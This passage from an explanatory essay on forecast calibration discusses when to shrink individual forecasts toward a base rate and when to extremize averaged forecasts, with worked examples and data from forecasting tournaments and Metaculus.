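Someone adjusting one person's forecast sees only the stated number, so the first grouping applies and the forecast should be shrunk. Averaging many people's forecasts of the same event is closer to the second grouping, which is one reason to treat averages differently.

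Harvey (1997) objected that "overconfidence" in the noise explanation means something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. A person can make random errors without having an inflated view of their own knowledge. The distinction matters more for preventing the error than for adjusting a forecast. Averaging someone's answers from several occasions cancels some of the noise, but it doesn't reduce a steady tendency to claim too much.

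### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model for measuring how much of forecasters' error comes from noise. In its introductory example, a forecaster estimates the probability that two flips of a fair coin will both be heads. The base rate is 25 percent, but a forecaster who learns the result of the first flip should say 50 percent after heads and 0 after tails. These forecasts vary only because the forecaster has information.

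Now suppose the forecaster hears about two flips without realizing that one of them has nothing to do with the outcome. They say 100 percent if both were heads and 0 otherwise. Their average forecast is still 25 percent, so they have no bias. But the event happens only half of the time when they say 100 percent, and one time in six when they say 0. The variance from information is 0.0625 and the variance from noise is 0.125, so the share to keep is one third. Moving each forecast two thirds of the way to 25 percent, on the probability scale this time, gives 50 percent and 16.7 percent, which match how often the event happens. This improves the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.167. Without the correction, the forecaster does worse than someone with no information who says 25 percent every time and scores 0.1875.

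The researchers applied the model to data from the Good Judgment Project. They took yes-or-no questions open for at most 180 days and recoded them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Changes happened about 19 percent of the time. The table gives their estimates for forecasts made 30 days before a question resolved. Positive bias means overestimating the chance of change. Information would be 1 for someone who knew everything. The last column is information divided by the sum of information and noise.

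| Forecasters | Bias | Information | Noise | Share to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 27 percent |
| Trained individuals | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 33 percent |
| Trained teams | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 40 percent |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 68 percent |

The training taught people to avoid biases such as neglecting base rates, but it worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for untrained individuals. Lower noise accounted for about half of that difference, lower bias for a third and more information for the rest. Superforecasters' lower noise partly reflects how the project chose them, since people with erratic forecasts rarely get consistently good scores.

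The model's full correction also removes the bias and accounts for what forecasters don't know. With the estimates for untrained individuals, it sharply lowers confident forecasts of change but hardly moves confident forecasts that nothing will change. A 90 percent forecast of change becomes about 30 percent, a 50 percent forecast becomes 21 percent, and a 10 percent forecast becomes 13 percent.

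These figures come from a fitted model that seems to go wrong near 0 and 100 percent. It would raise a superforecaster's 1 percent to about 6 percent, although the rounding study found that similar changes made superforecasters' scores much worse. One possible reason is that the researchers replaced forecasts of 0 and 100 percent with 0.01 and 99.99 percent, which are so extreme on the model's scale that they may inflate the estimate of noise. Satopää and colleagues also acknowledge that their noise term might absorb patterns that the model misses.

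The model assumes that forecasters don't know how noisy their forecasts are. Someone who did know would shrink their own forecast before stating it, so shrinking it again would be a mistake.

A noisy forecast doesn't always need shrinking. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues show in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that if a forecaster's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from the evidence, the forecasts end up too close to the base rate. In an extreme case, a forecaster always states half the log-odds that the evidence supports, and the right correction is to double them.

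### How well calibrated are individuals?

The largest study of individuals' calibration in a forecasting tournament found only slight overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 Good Judgment Project participants on 344 questions, leaving out the superforecasters. On average, participants gave the outcome they considered most likely a 65.4 percent chance, and it happened 63.3 percent of the time. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points. An hour of training reduced this to 2.0 points, and training combined with teamwork reduced it to 0.7.

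The exception was forecasts of 100 percent, which came true only 84 percent of the time, while forecasts of 95 percent came true 90 percent of the time. The 100 percent forecasts that people made soon after a question opened were the worst. The tournament's sponsor had tried to leave out questions whose answers seemed more than 90 percent certain, so participants had little reason to be certain of any answer.

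These forecasters look far better calibrated than we would expect from the model of bias and noise, probably because Moore and colleagues counted confident forecasts of "yes" and "no" together. If most of the confident forecasts were that nothing would change, and most of those were right, the combined results would look good even if confident forecasts of change were often wrong.

Quick answers to survey questions are much worse. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges and schools. Most questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that participants gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of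 the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50 percent to every question. Ninety-six percent of the participants would have scored better if they had been less certain on every question.

The officials' high and low forecasts need different corrections. A linear correction in log-odds that turns 90 percent into 57 and 10 percent into 32 shrinks every forecast toward 42 percent, keeping about 24 percent of its original distance in log-odds. The target is below 50 percent because the officials were too ready to believe the statements put to them. When Friedman gave different officials opposite versions of the same question, their average probabilities added up to 110 percent instead of 100.

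The survey measured intuition, whereas officials spend far more effort on real decisions. The smaller set of 2,546 forecasts showed even more overconfidence than the questions about facts, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

Some professionals are underconfident instead. Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence unit covering the Middle East and Africa in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. The analysts put 94 percent of their forecasts on the correct side of 50 percent, but their probabilities were too close to 50. The best correction multiplied the log-odds by 2.2, which turns 75 percent into 92 and 90 percent into 99. It reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

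This correction would have made the officials' forecasts worse, because it would have raised their 90 percent forecasts, which were right 57 percent of the time, to 99 percent. Mandel and Barnes advise other intelligence organizations to study their own forecasts before copying it. They also chose the factor using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, and left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was unclear.

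Managers reviewed the Canadian forecasts and colleagues often contributed to them, so the forecasts may share some of the caution of averaged ones. Mandel and Barnes think accountability also contributed to the underconfidence, since analysts had to defend their forecasts to sceptical readers. The analysts were most underconfident on the hardest and most important questions. Advice to be less certain helps only people who are too certain, and another paper, *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, warns that telling all analysts to beware of overconfidence will mainly make them underconfident.

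Public records suggest that newcomers' forecasts need much more shrinking toward 50 percent than those of regular forecasters. PredictionBook is a website where hobbyists record predictions and judge the outcomes themselves. In a set of 47,548 predictions, users with only one prediction had an average Brier score of 0.245, barely better than answering 50 percent. Moving their forecasts 48 percent of the way to 50 percent would have improved the score to 0.220. For users with more than 100 predictions, the best move was only 6 percent of the way, which would have improved the score from 0.153 to 0.152.

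This doesn't show that practice reduces overconfidence. Users with more than 100 predictions were about as overconfident on their last 50 as on their first 50, so perhaps the better forecasters were more likely to stay. The tournament participants didn't become better calibrated with more years of experience either.

### Choosing the target

On PredictionBook, events happened less often than users predicted at most probability levels, especially when the events were years away. The high forecasts and many of the low ones were too high. Shrinking toward 50 percent would have improved the high forecasts but worsened the low ones. Shrinking toward a target well below 50 percent could have improved more of the forecasts.

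The target matters even more if a forecaster has a strong bias. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that scientists gave the trials they were leading an average 72 percent chance of closing on time, and 13 percent did. Their Brier score was 0.52. Answering 50 percent for every trial would have scored 0.25, and using the base rate would have scored 0.14.

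The base rate in that comparison comes from the trials themselves, so nobody could have known it exactly in advance. But even a rough estimate from earlier trials would probably have been a better target than 50 percent.

### Who should use a cap?

A cap helps people who often say 0 or 100 percent without a record that justifies it. The table applies a cap at 5 and 95 percent to some of the results above, treating every question as yes-or-no. The last column replaces each forecast with the frequency researchers later observed, which is the best any correction could do.

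| Forecast | Came true | Brier score as stated | After the cap | After the best correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, 90 percent | 57 percent | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.245 |
| Officials, 10 percent | 32 percent | 0.266 | 0.266 | 0.218 |
| Tournament participants, 95 percent | 90 percent | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Tournament participants, 100 percent | 84 percent | 0.160 | 0.147 | 0.134 |

The cap achieves about half of the possible improvement in the tournament participants' forecasts expressed with certainty. It does not improve the officials' forecasts of 10 and 90 percent, where the possible improvement is larger.

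Shrinking in log-odds can't replace the cap entirely, because the log-odds of 100 percent are infinite and any fraction of them is still infinite. Shrinking also keeps forecasts in the same order, so it can't correct people whose 100 percent forecasts come true less often than their 95 percent ones. For an untrained forecaster who is often certain, it makes sense to cap first and then shrink toward the base rate.

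Given the rounding results, superforecasters should avoid a 5 percent cap and shrink only a little, if at all. The Canadian analysts needed neither a cap nor shrinking.

For everyone else, the main advantage of shrinking toward the base rate is that it treats low and high forecasts differently. If the base rate is 10 percent and forecasts move halfway toward it in log odds, a forecast of 2 percent becomes 4.5 percent, close to the result of a 5 percent floor. A forecast of 95 percent becomes 59 percent, while a cap at 95 percent would leave it unchanged.

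## Why are averaged forecasts too close to 50 percent?

Noise often makes one person's forecasts too extreme, but much of it cancels when we average many people's forecasts. The average then tends to be too close to 50 percent. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two explanations in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. First, a forecast near 0 or 100 percent has more room to err toward 50 percent than away from it. Second, each forecaster stays closer to 50 percent to allow for not knowing things that others in the group know. A better way of averaging can fix the first problem but not the second.

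### Errors near the ends of the scale

Suppose the evidence supports 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. One forecaster reads it correctly and says 90 percent. A second overstates the odds by a factor of 9 and says 98.8 percent, and a third understates them by the same factor and says 50 percent. The two errors are the same size in log-odds, but the average of the three probabilities is 79.6 percent. The low forecast is 40 points too low, while the high one is less than 9 points too high, because no forecast can be more than 10 points above 90.

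The median of the three forecasts is 90 percent. Averaging their log-odds and converting the result back to a probability also gives 90 percent. Baron and colleagues say that the median avoids the problem and that the mean of the log-odds "arguably" does. Averaging log-odds works here because the errors on that scale are equally large in both directions. It fails if any forecast is exactly 0 or 100 percent.

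### Ignorance that the group does not share

*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes uncertainty that nobody in a group can remove from uncertainty that comes from one person's ignorance. Exchange rates mostly involve the first kind, because experts predict them about as well as an average reader of the *Wall Street Journal*. A rigged election in an obscure country involves more of the second, since somebody already knows the result.

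People who know little about a question sensibly stay close to their starting point, but this can pull the group's average toward 50 percent. Suppose half of a group knows nothing and says 50 percent, while the other half has good reason to say 90 percent. The average is 70 percent. Averaging the log-odds instead gives only 75 percent, and the median, halfway between the two middle forecasts, is also 70 percent.

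Ungar and colleagues asked forecasters to rate their own expertise, so that those who knew more could be given more weight. Using the ratings barely improved the combined forecast, because people were poor judges of how much they knew compared with the rest of the group.

### Two clues are stronger than one

The same problem arises when everyone is equally well informed. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50 percent, which is odds of 1. Each then finds a different piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 7/3, and so forecasts 70 percent. Someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds by 7/3 twice, to get 49/9, or 84 percent. The mean, the median and the mean of the log-odds of their forecasts all give 70 percent.

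This calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the event happens. If n forecasters start from the same probability b and have independent evidence, the combined forecast is

logit(combined p) = logit(b) + the sum of (logit(p) − logit(b)) over all n forecasters.

This is the same as averaging the log-odds and then extremizing away from b with a factor of n.

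The combined forecast depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose the two forecasters start at 10 percent instead, and each says 20 percent after seeing some evidence. Each piece of evidence has raised the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, which multiplies them by 9/4. Multiplying 1/9 by 9/4 twice gives odds of 9/16, or 36 percent. Doubling the log-odds of 20 percent, which assumes a starting point of 50 percent, would give about 6 percent, because each forecast would then count as evidence against the event.

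*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) applies extremizing to forecasts of when AI will be able to do nearly all human work. It says that in a forecasting tournament, an accurate algorithm would turn a diverse group's 30 percent into 15 or 10 percent. It suggests that someone who takes other people's views into account might lower an estimate of about 20 percent by the same ratios, to 10 or 7 percent. Lowering the estimate is right only if people started from a probability above 20 percent.

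Few groups have fully independent evidence. If ten people started at 50 percent and each said 70 percent, the formula would give 99.98 percent. Most of them have probably read the same news, so that figure is far too high.

### Why calibrated forecasters have an underconfident average

The coin in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* also shows how an average can be underconfident even if every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a different past flip and forecast whether the next flip will be heads. An expert who saw heads should say 2/3, and one who saw tails should say 1/3. If both saw heads, the average of their forecasts is 2/3, but the correct probability given both flips is 3/4. So when the average forecast is 67 percent, the coin lands heads 75 percent of the time.

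Multiplying the odds as before would give 80 percent, which is too high. The two past flips aren't independent even once we know the result of the next flip, because all three depend on the coin's bias. The right extremizing factor is 1.58 instead of 2. If ten experts each saw a different flip and all ten were heads, the right answer would be 11/12, or 92 percent, which requires a factor of about 3.5 instead of 10.

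In the two-expert example, one expert working alone has an average Brier score of 0.222. Averaging the two experts' forecasts improves the score to 0.213, and combining them correctly improves it to 0.208. The further gain from extremizing is therefore about half the gain from averaging.

Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that any weighted average of calibrated forecasts is too close to the base rate if it gives some weight to at least two forecasters who sometimes disagree.

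The more a calibrated forecaster knows, the more their forecasts vary from question to question, and the proof relies on this. With no information they always give the base rate, and with complete information they always give 0 or 100 percent. Forecasts that combine everyone's information should therefore vary at least as much as the best-informed person's. But averaging makes forecasts vary less, because high and low forecasts partly cancel. In the coin example, the variance is 0.028 for one expert, 0.019 for the average and 0.042 for the correct combination. Medians also tend to vary less than individual forecasts, so using the median doesn't solve the problem.

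The theorem is about distance from the base rate, which is 50 percent in the coin example. It also assumes that the forecasters are calibrated. If they are overconfident enough, their average may need no extremizing.

### Evidence from the Good Judgment Project

Ungar and colleagues tested these ideas on forecasts from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, when more than 2,000 people forecast dozens of international political events. They tried giving more weight to people who did well on tests of intelligence, political knowledge and numeracy, giving less weight to old forecasts, and pushing the average away from 50 percent. The last change helped most, and using the median instead of the average helped almost as much.

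Ungar and colleagues set the strength of the push between 3 and 4, where 1 would leave the average unchanged. In the log-odds formula, a factor of 3 turns an average of 70 percent into 93, and a factor of 4 turns it into 97. The strength was so high partly because they averaged probabilities, so the push had to correct both problems. In the example with three forecasters, correcting the first problem alone takes a factor of 1.6. Ungar and colleagues say there is no reason to think their setting is best for all questions. They add that one could argue for no push at all if everyone gives the same forecast.

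Pushing each person's forecast away from 50 percent before averaging worked much worse than pushing the average. One reason is that forecasts of 0 and 100 percent have infinite log-odds. Another is probably that pushing an individual forecast also magnifies its noise.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, averaged log-odds instead of probabilities. Their model assumes that all experts are timid to the same degree. Each expert's log-odds equal the correct log-odds divided by a shared number a, plus a random error. Averaging the experts' log-odds cancels most of the random errors, and multiplying by a then removes the shared timidity:

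logit(combined p) = a × the average of logit(p) over all experts.

For example, forecasts of 60, 70 and 80 percent have average log-odds of 0.88, which corresponds to 70.7 percent. If a is 2, the average log-odds are doubled and the combined forecast is 85.3 percent.

The method was more accurate than several common ways of combining forecasts when tested on more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. It has only one number to fit, so it is less likely than a more complicated method to pick up chance patterns in the data. But 69 events is a small sample, and the method uses the same factor for every question, even though experts have more evidence in common on some questions than on others.

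*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) raises a further concern, which is that the tournament's scoring may have rewarded exaggeration. The organizers averaged each question's daily Brier scores over the days it was open, and a question could close early if the event happened. The paper imagines an event that has a 60 percent chance of happening during the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards. If it happens, only the early forecasts count. If it doesn't, the early forecasts make up half of the score, and forecasts of 0 during the second half make up the rest. An early forecast of q then has an expected score of about

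0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4 × q²/2.

The best value of q is 75 percent, even though the true chance is 60 percent. Forecasting 75 instead of 60 improves the expected score from 0.168 to 0.150, but with a proper score, the same change would worsen the expected score from 0.24 to 0.2625.

This incentive could make extremizing look better than it is for forecasts above 50 percent. It can't explain a benefit from lowering forecasts already below 50 percent, because questions that close early when an event happens reward higher forecasts. The paper also considers whether the scoring rule gave the Good Judgment Project an unfair advantage of 10 to 20 percent. The project would still have won, because the median of its superforecasters' forecasts was 35 to 72 percent more accurate than the forecasts of any other research team.

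### How overlap determines the right factor

The forecasts may not show how much to extremize. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket with a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it is the two-headed one. Each sees a flip of that coin come up heads, so each says 2/3. The right combined answer is 2/3 if they saw the same flip but 4/5 if they saw different flips, even though their individual forecasts are 2/3 in both cases.

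Their model extends this idea to any number of forecasters. It represents everything relevant to a question as a large pool of small positive and negative pieces of information. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees some fraction δ of the pool, and any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their information in common. If everyone gives the best forecast based on what they see, the right factor for N forecasters is

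γ × √(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

This factor applies on the probit scale, which is like log-odds but uses the bell curve to convert probabilities. The table applies the formula to ten forecasters who each see a tenth of the pool and whose average forecast is 60 percent.

| Share of information that any two forecasters have in common | Factor | 60 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|
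| 20 percent | 4.2 | 86 |
| 50 percent | 1.9 | 69 |
| 80 percent | 1.2 | 62 |
| 100 percent | 1.0 | 60 |

The number of forecasters matters much less than how much their information overlaps. The average forecast of ten people who share half their information needs a factor of about 1.9, slightly less than the log-odds formula gives for two people with independent evidence.

The factor also rises with how much each person knows, if the share they have in common stays the same. But people who know almost everything relevant to a question must have most of that knowledge in common. Satopää and colleagues use this to explain why teams of superforecasters needed little extremizing. Team members were well informed and discussed the questions with each other, so each person's forecast left out little evidence.

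In principle, this model can estimate the right factor from the forecasts on a single question, without past outcomes. Forecasts far from 50 percent suggest that people know a lot, and forecasts close to each other suggest that they know the same things. Satopää and colleagues tested the model on 44 superforecasters and 123 events, with about 24 forecasts per event. The model had a better Brier score than averages of probabilities, log-odds or probits, and the average of probabilities did worst.

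They describe the test as a simple illustration. The model assumes that each event starts with a 50 percent chance, but only 23 of the 123 events (19 percent) happened. Pushing low forecasts lower would therefore score well on such questions even if the model were wrong about how much information the forecasters shared.

In the model, extremizing doesn't always help. For a particular set of forecasts, the factor that would turn the average into the forecast of someone with all the group's information can be any number, even a negative one. But if some forecasters know more than others, the ideal factor for an average on the probit scale is more likely to be above 1 than below it.

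### Where 1.73 comes from

The factor of 1.73 comes from Neyman and Roughgarden, who wanted a rule for cases in which nobody knows how much the experts' information overlaps. Their formula moves the average estimate away from the prior, which is the expected value before anyone sees evidence:

new estimate = prior + d × (average estimate − prior).

In their example, GDP has historically grown by 3 percent a year, and three models predict growth of 3.5, 1.5 and −1 percent. The average is 1.33 percent, which is 1.67 points below the 3 percent prior. Their value of d for three experts is 1.42, and multiplying the gap by d puts the new estimate 2.36 points below the prior, at 0.64 percent.

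To choose d, they imagine an adversary who decides what each expert knows in order to make the formula perform badly. They measure performance against someone who has all the experts' evidence. If that person could reduce the prior's squared error by 10 units and the formula reduces it by 6, the formula scores 60 percent.

Without any restriction on the adversary, no formula can guarantee an improvement. For example, suppose two experts each see a separate fair coin flip and forecast whether the flips differ. Each expert says 50 percent whatever they see, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden's assumption of diminishing returns from additional experts excludes such cases. The exact condition, called projective substitutes, is that when any two groups of experts learn the same additional evidence, the first group becomes no worse at predicting the second group's estimate.

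The table gives the share of the possible improvement that each method guarantees under this condition.

| Number of experts | One expert at random | Plain average | Extremized average | Factor d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 percent | 70.6 percent | 76.0 percent | 1.29 |
| 3 | 33.3 percent | 52.0 percent | 59.6 percent | 1.42 |
| 5 | 20.0 percent | 33.6 percent | 41.2 percent | 1.53 |
| 7 | 14.3 percent | 24.8 percent | 31.4 percent | 1.58 |

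The guarantees get weaker as the group grows because a large group can collectively know far more than any one member. For k experts, the factor is

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1).

As k grows, the square root approaches √3 × k and the whole expression approaches √3, or about 1.73. For ten experts, the expression is 1.62.

The factor that multiplies the average estimate is a compromise between two extremes. Suppose the quantity is the sum of k independent numbers, each with a prior mean of zero, and each of k experts sees a different one. Each expert's best estimate of the total is the number they saw, so the average estimate is the true total divided by k, and the right factor is k. If all the experts have seen the same evidence, the right factor is 1. With 100 experts, the right factor could be 1 or 100, and the formula gives 1.72.

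If two forecasters start at 10 percent and both move to 20, the formula cautiously raises their average to 22.9 percent. This is far too low if their evidence is independent, which would justify 36 percent. But if both have seen the same evidence and the right answer is 20, the error is only 2.9 points.

For two experts, Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no method can guarantee more than 76.0 percent of the possible improvement. They don't prove that their factor is the best for larger groups. When the number of experts, k, is large, their factor guarantees about 2.6/k of the possible improvement, and they show only that no fixed factor can guarantee more than about 4/k. They note that their factor agrees with what Satopää and Ungar found in data.

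The result depends on knowing the prior, the starting point the experts share. If their evidence has moved several experts upward from the prior, all the evidence together would probably move them further. Someone who doesn't know the prior can't tell which way the evidence moved them. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that without the prior, no method can do much better than a plain average. For seven experts, the best possible guarantee is at most 26.5 percent, compared with 24.8 percent for the average. Carla, who always pushes forecasts away from 50 percent, is in effect assuming that every group of forecasters started there.

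### What extremizing changed in the tournament forecasts

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues used their model of bias, information and noise to find out why some ways of combining forecasts work better than others. They analysed four years of Good Judgment Project forecasts, again recoding each question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo.

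For untrained individuals forecasting 30 days before a question resolved, averaging probabilities reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. Greater bias and less information offset about 0.02 of that, leaving a net improvement of 0.05. Averaging on the probit scale avoided most of this loss because it reduced noise while leaving bias and information almost unchanged, as we would expect of a method that fixes the first of Baron and colleagues' problems but not the second.

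Satopää and colleagues compared these averages with a method that uses the disagreement between forecasters to estimate how much is noise and how much comes from different evidence. With crowds this large, the method usually pushes the probit average away from a chosen starting point, which they set at 50 percent. It reduced noise and bias, increased information, and was more accurate than any of the simple averages. About half of the improvement came from lower noise. Lower bias accounted for more of the rest when questions were far from resolving, and added information accounted for more when they were close. The researchers suggest that forecasters know roughly the same things about distant events, while news about imminent ones reaches some people before others.

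They also tried a version of Platt scaling on the probit scale, fitted to past outcomes. They combined it with extra weight for recent forecasts and for forecasters who had been accurate or updated often. The scaling accounted for nearly all of the reduction in bias and most of the increase in information, while the weighting reduced noise. On questions far from resolving, the scaling sometimes added noise, probably because it fitted chance patterns in the past data.

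Extremizing a forecast, or pushing it away from 50 percent, can add information in this model without adding evidence. The model defines information as how strongly forecasts move with the outcome, so information rises when an overly cautious average moves further in the right direction. The reduction in bias also depends on the questions. Forecasters overestimated the chance of change, and extremizing partly corrected this by lowering every forecast that was already below 50 percent. It might not have reduced bias on questions where forecasters underestimated the chance of change.

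For superforecasters, the differences between the methods that needed no past outcomes were small and not statistically significant. Averaging also did as well as the methods fitted to past outcomes, except shortly before questions resolved. These results cast some doubt on the overlap model's advantage on 123 events.

The researchers then built ten-person crowds from different mixes of teammates and people who had worked alone. The extremizing method did better in crowds of people who had worked alone. In crowds made up almost entirely of teammates, it did worse than a simple probit average because it treated some of their noise as differences in evidence.

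Satopää and colleagues therefore suggest that, instead of extremizing, forecasters share their evidence before anyone averages their forecasts. If the two people who each said 70 percent had told each other what they knew, both should have said 84 percent, and their average would have been 84 percent too.

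## When does extremizing make an average worse?

Extremizing makes an average worse if the forecasters have already shared their evidence. Suppose the two people who would each have said 70 percent alone compare notes and both say 84 percent. Doubling the log-odds of their average was right when they worked separately, but now it would count all of their evidence twice and give 97 percent.

### Evidence that the average already contains

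Forecasters can share evidence just by seeing each other's forecasts. Suppose the first person publishes a forecast of 70 percent. The second sees it, adds their own evidence and says 84 percent. Averaging their log-odds gives 78 percent, and extremizing by a factor of 4/3 gives the right answer, 84 percent. A factor of 2 would give 93 percent, because it counts the first person's evidence twice. The more people see of each other's forecasts, the less extremizing is needed. On sites such as Metaculus, forecasters can often see the group's current forecast before giving their own.

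Someone may also have extremized the published number already, as the Good Judgment Project's algorithm did in its last step. A factor of 1.73 turns an average of 70 percent into 81 percent. Applying it a second time gives 93 percent, the same as applying a factor of 3 once.

Extremizing a market price requires even more caution. Traders see the price before they bet, and those with better information can keep buying until the price reflects it. Suppose events priced at 70 cents on the dollar happened 81 percent of the time. Buying those contracts would earn 11 cents each on average, and traders who noticed would push the price up. Extremizing a price therefore implies that traders have missed a profitable bet. That can happen, especially with unlikely events, because a small mispricing may not be worth correcting when traders must pay fees and tie up their money for months.

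### When the right answer is closer to the base rate

Averages of calibrated forecasts are too close to the base rate overall, but not on every question. In *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022) look for cases in which the average should be made less extreme, which they call antiextremizing. They build "Bayesian ensembles" by inferring the evidence that would justify each forecast, adding up that evidence, counting the base rate only once, and converting the total into a probability.

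An example in the earlier version by Lichtendahl and colleagues works like the coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Two experts each see two past flips, one of which they share. The first saw two heads and says 75 percent. The second saw one head and one tail and says 50 percent, so the average is 62.5 percent. The shared flip must have been heads, because the first expert saw only heads. Together they saw two heads and one tail, so the right answer is 60 percent, and extremizing would move the average further from it. If they had seen four separate flips, the right answer would have been 67 percent, and extremizing would have helped.

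Pushing an average away from the base rate can make it worse when the forecasts fall on both sides of that rate, even if the forecasters share no evidence. Suppose the base rate is 20 percent, or odds of 1/4, and two forecasters have independent evidence. One says 40 percent, so their evidence multiplied the odds by 8/3. The other says 10 percent, so theirs multiplied the odds by 4/9. Applying both to the base rate gives odds of 8/27, or 23 percent. The average of the two forecasts is 25 percent, which is already too far from the base rate.

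If the second forecaster had said 30 percent instead, both pieces of evidence would raise the probability. The combined forecast would be 53 percent, far above the average of 35 percent.

The average is wrong in the first case because the two pieces of evidence nearly cancel, but the rise from 20 to 40 percent is twice as many points as the fall from 20 to 10. Averaging log-odds fixes this and gives 21.4 percent, which needs a small push away from the base rate to reach 23. It doesn't fix the coin example, where it gives 63.4 percent and the right answer is still 60. So the warning sign matters most for plain averages of probabilities and for forecasters who share evidence.

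On several public data sets, the ensembles of Lichtendahl and colleagues made the average less extreme in 18 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the data set. This happened much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

The earlier version used data on about 1.06 million mortgages, of which 8.5 percent defaulted, and 72,983 used cars, of which 12.3 percent were defective. For each data set, Lichtendahl and colleagues combined the forecasts of three machine-learning models, and the ensemble made the average less extreme in about a fifth of cases. The log score improved from 0.2347 to 0.2327 on the mortgages and from 0.2966 to 0.2925 on the cars. But an existing method based on averaging log-odds scored nearly as well, at 0.2329 and 0.2928. The researchers also chose one of the ensemble's settings by its score on the same cases, which could explain such a small lead.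 And three models trained on the same records probably share more information than most groups of people do, so the percentages may not apply to human forecasters.

### Groups that lean the wrong way

If a group's average is on the wrong side of 50 percent, extremizing moves it further from the truth. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, examined 910 tasks in which people judged statements about science, state capitals, the prices of artworks and American football. One false statement was that Jacksonville is the capital of Florida, which is easy to believe because Jacksonville is large and well known. The average was on the wrong side of 50 percent for 263 of the 473 false statements, but for only 21 of the 437 true ones.

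High and low averages therefore needed different adjustments. Of the statements with an average above 50 percent, 61 percent were true, compared with 9 percent of those with an average below 50 percent. Moving an average from 70 to 81 percent improves the expected Brier score only if more than 76 percent of such statements are true. Peker and Wilkening found that extremized averages typically overstated the chance that a statement was true.

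Extremizing has worked better on tournament questions. Powell, Satopää and colleagues report in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* that the average forecast was on the right side of 50 percent for about 91 percent of 462 Good Judgment Project questions. But only about 20 percent of the events happened, so always answering "no" would have been right about 80 percent of the time.

### The dispute over Metaculus

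Sevilla compared extremizing with several simpler methods on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. The table shows versions that give more weight to recent forecasts.

| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting 36 percent every time | 0.230 | 0.652 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Extremized away from 50 percent, factor fitted to these questions (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
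| Extremized away from 50 percent, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Extremized away from 36 percent, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Metaculus' own combined prediction, available for 774 of the questions, scored 0.111 and 0.361. Giving more weight to recent forecasts mattered more than extremizing did. Without that weighting, the average of log-odds had a Brier score of 0.130 instead of 0.116.

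Nobody knew in advance that 36 percent of the questions would resolve yes, but forecasters could have made a reasonable guess. When Sevilla recalculated the share after each question resolved, it was between 28 and 37 percent about 90 percent of the time. The result would still have depended on the guess. Extremizing by a factor of 1.73 moves an average of 50 percent to 67 percent if the guess is 28 percent, but to 60 percent if the guess is 37 percent.

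Using 36 percent instead of 50 as the starting point also raises every extremized forecast by about 0.4 in log-odds. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting forecasts that were generally too low, rather than not extreme enough.

Critics object that the factor is an extra number that analysts choose after seeing the outcomes. Unless a group is perfectly calibrated, some factor other than 1 will nearly always improve its past scores, but the same factor may not improve future ones. The data may also leave the best factor very uncertain. Sevilla cites a confidence interval of 1.16 to 3.92 for the 69 geopolitical events that Satopää, Baron and colleagues studied. A factor of 1.16 changes an average of 70 percent to 73 percent, while 3.92 changes it to 97 percent. On about 850 Metaculus questions, a factor of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score of the average log-odds but worsened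 the log score from 0.370 to 0.386.

The critics also argue that a group may stop being underconfident. By Metaculus' own measure, its forecasts were 22 percent underconfident before 2020 but only 4 percent from 2020 until the dispute in 2021. An extremizing factor that suited the older questions would have been too strong for the newer ones.

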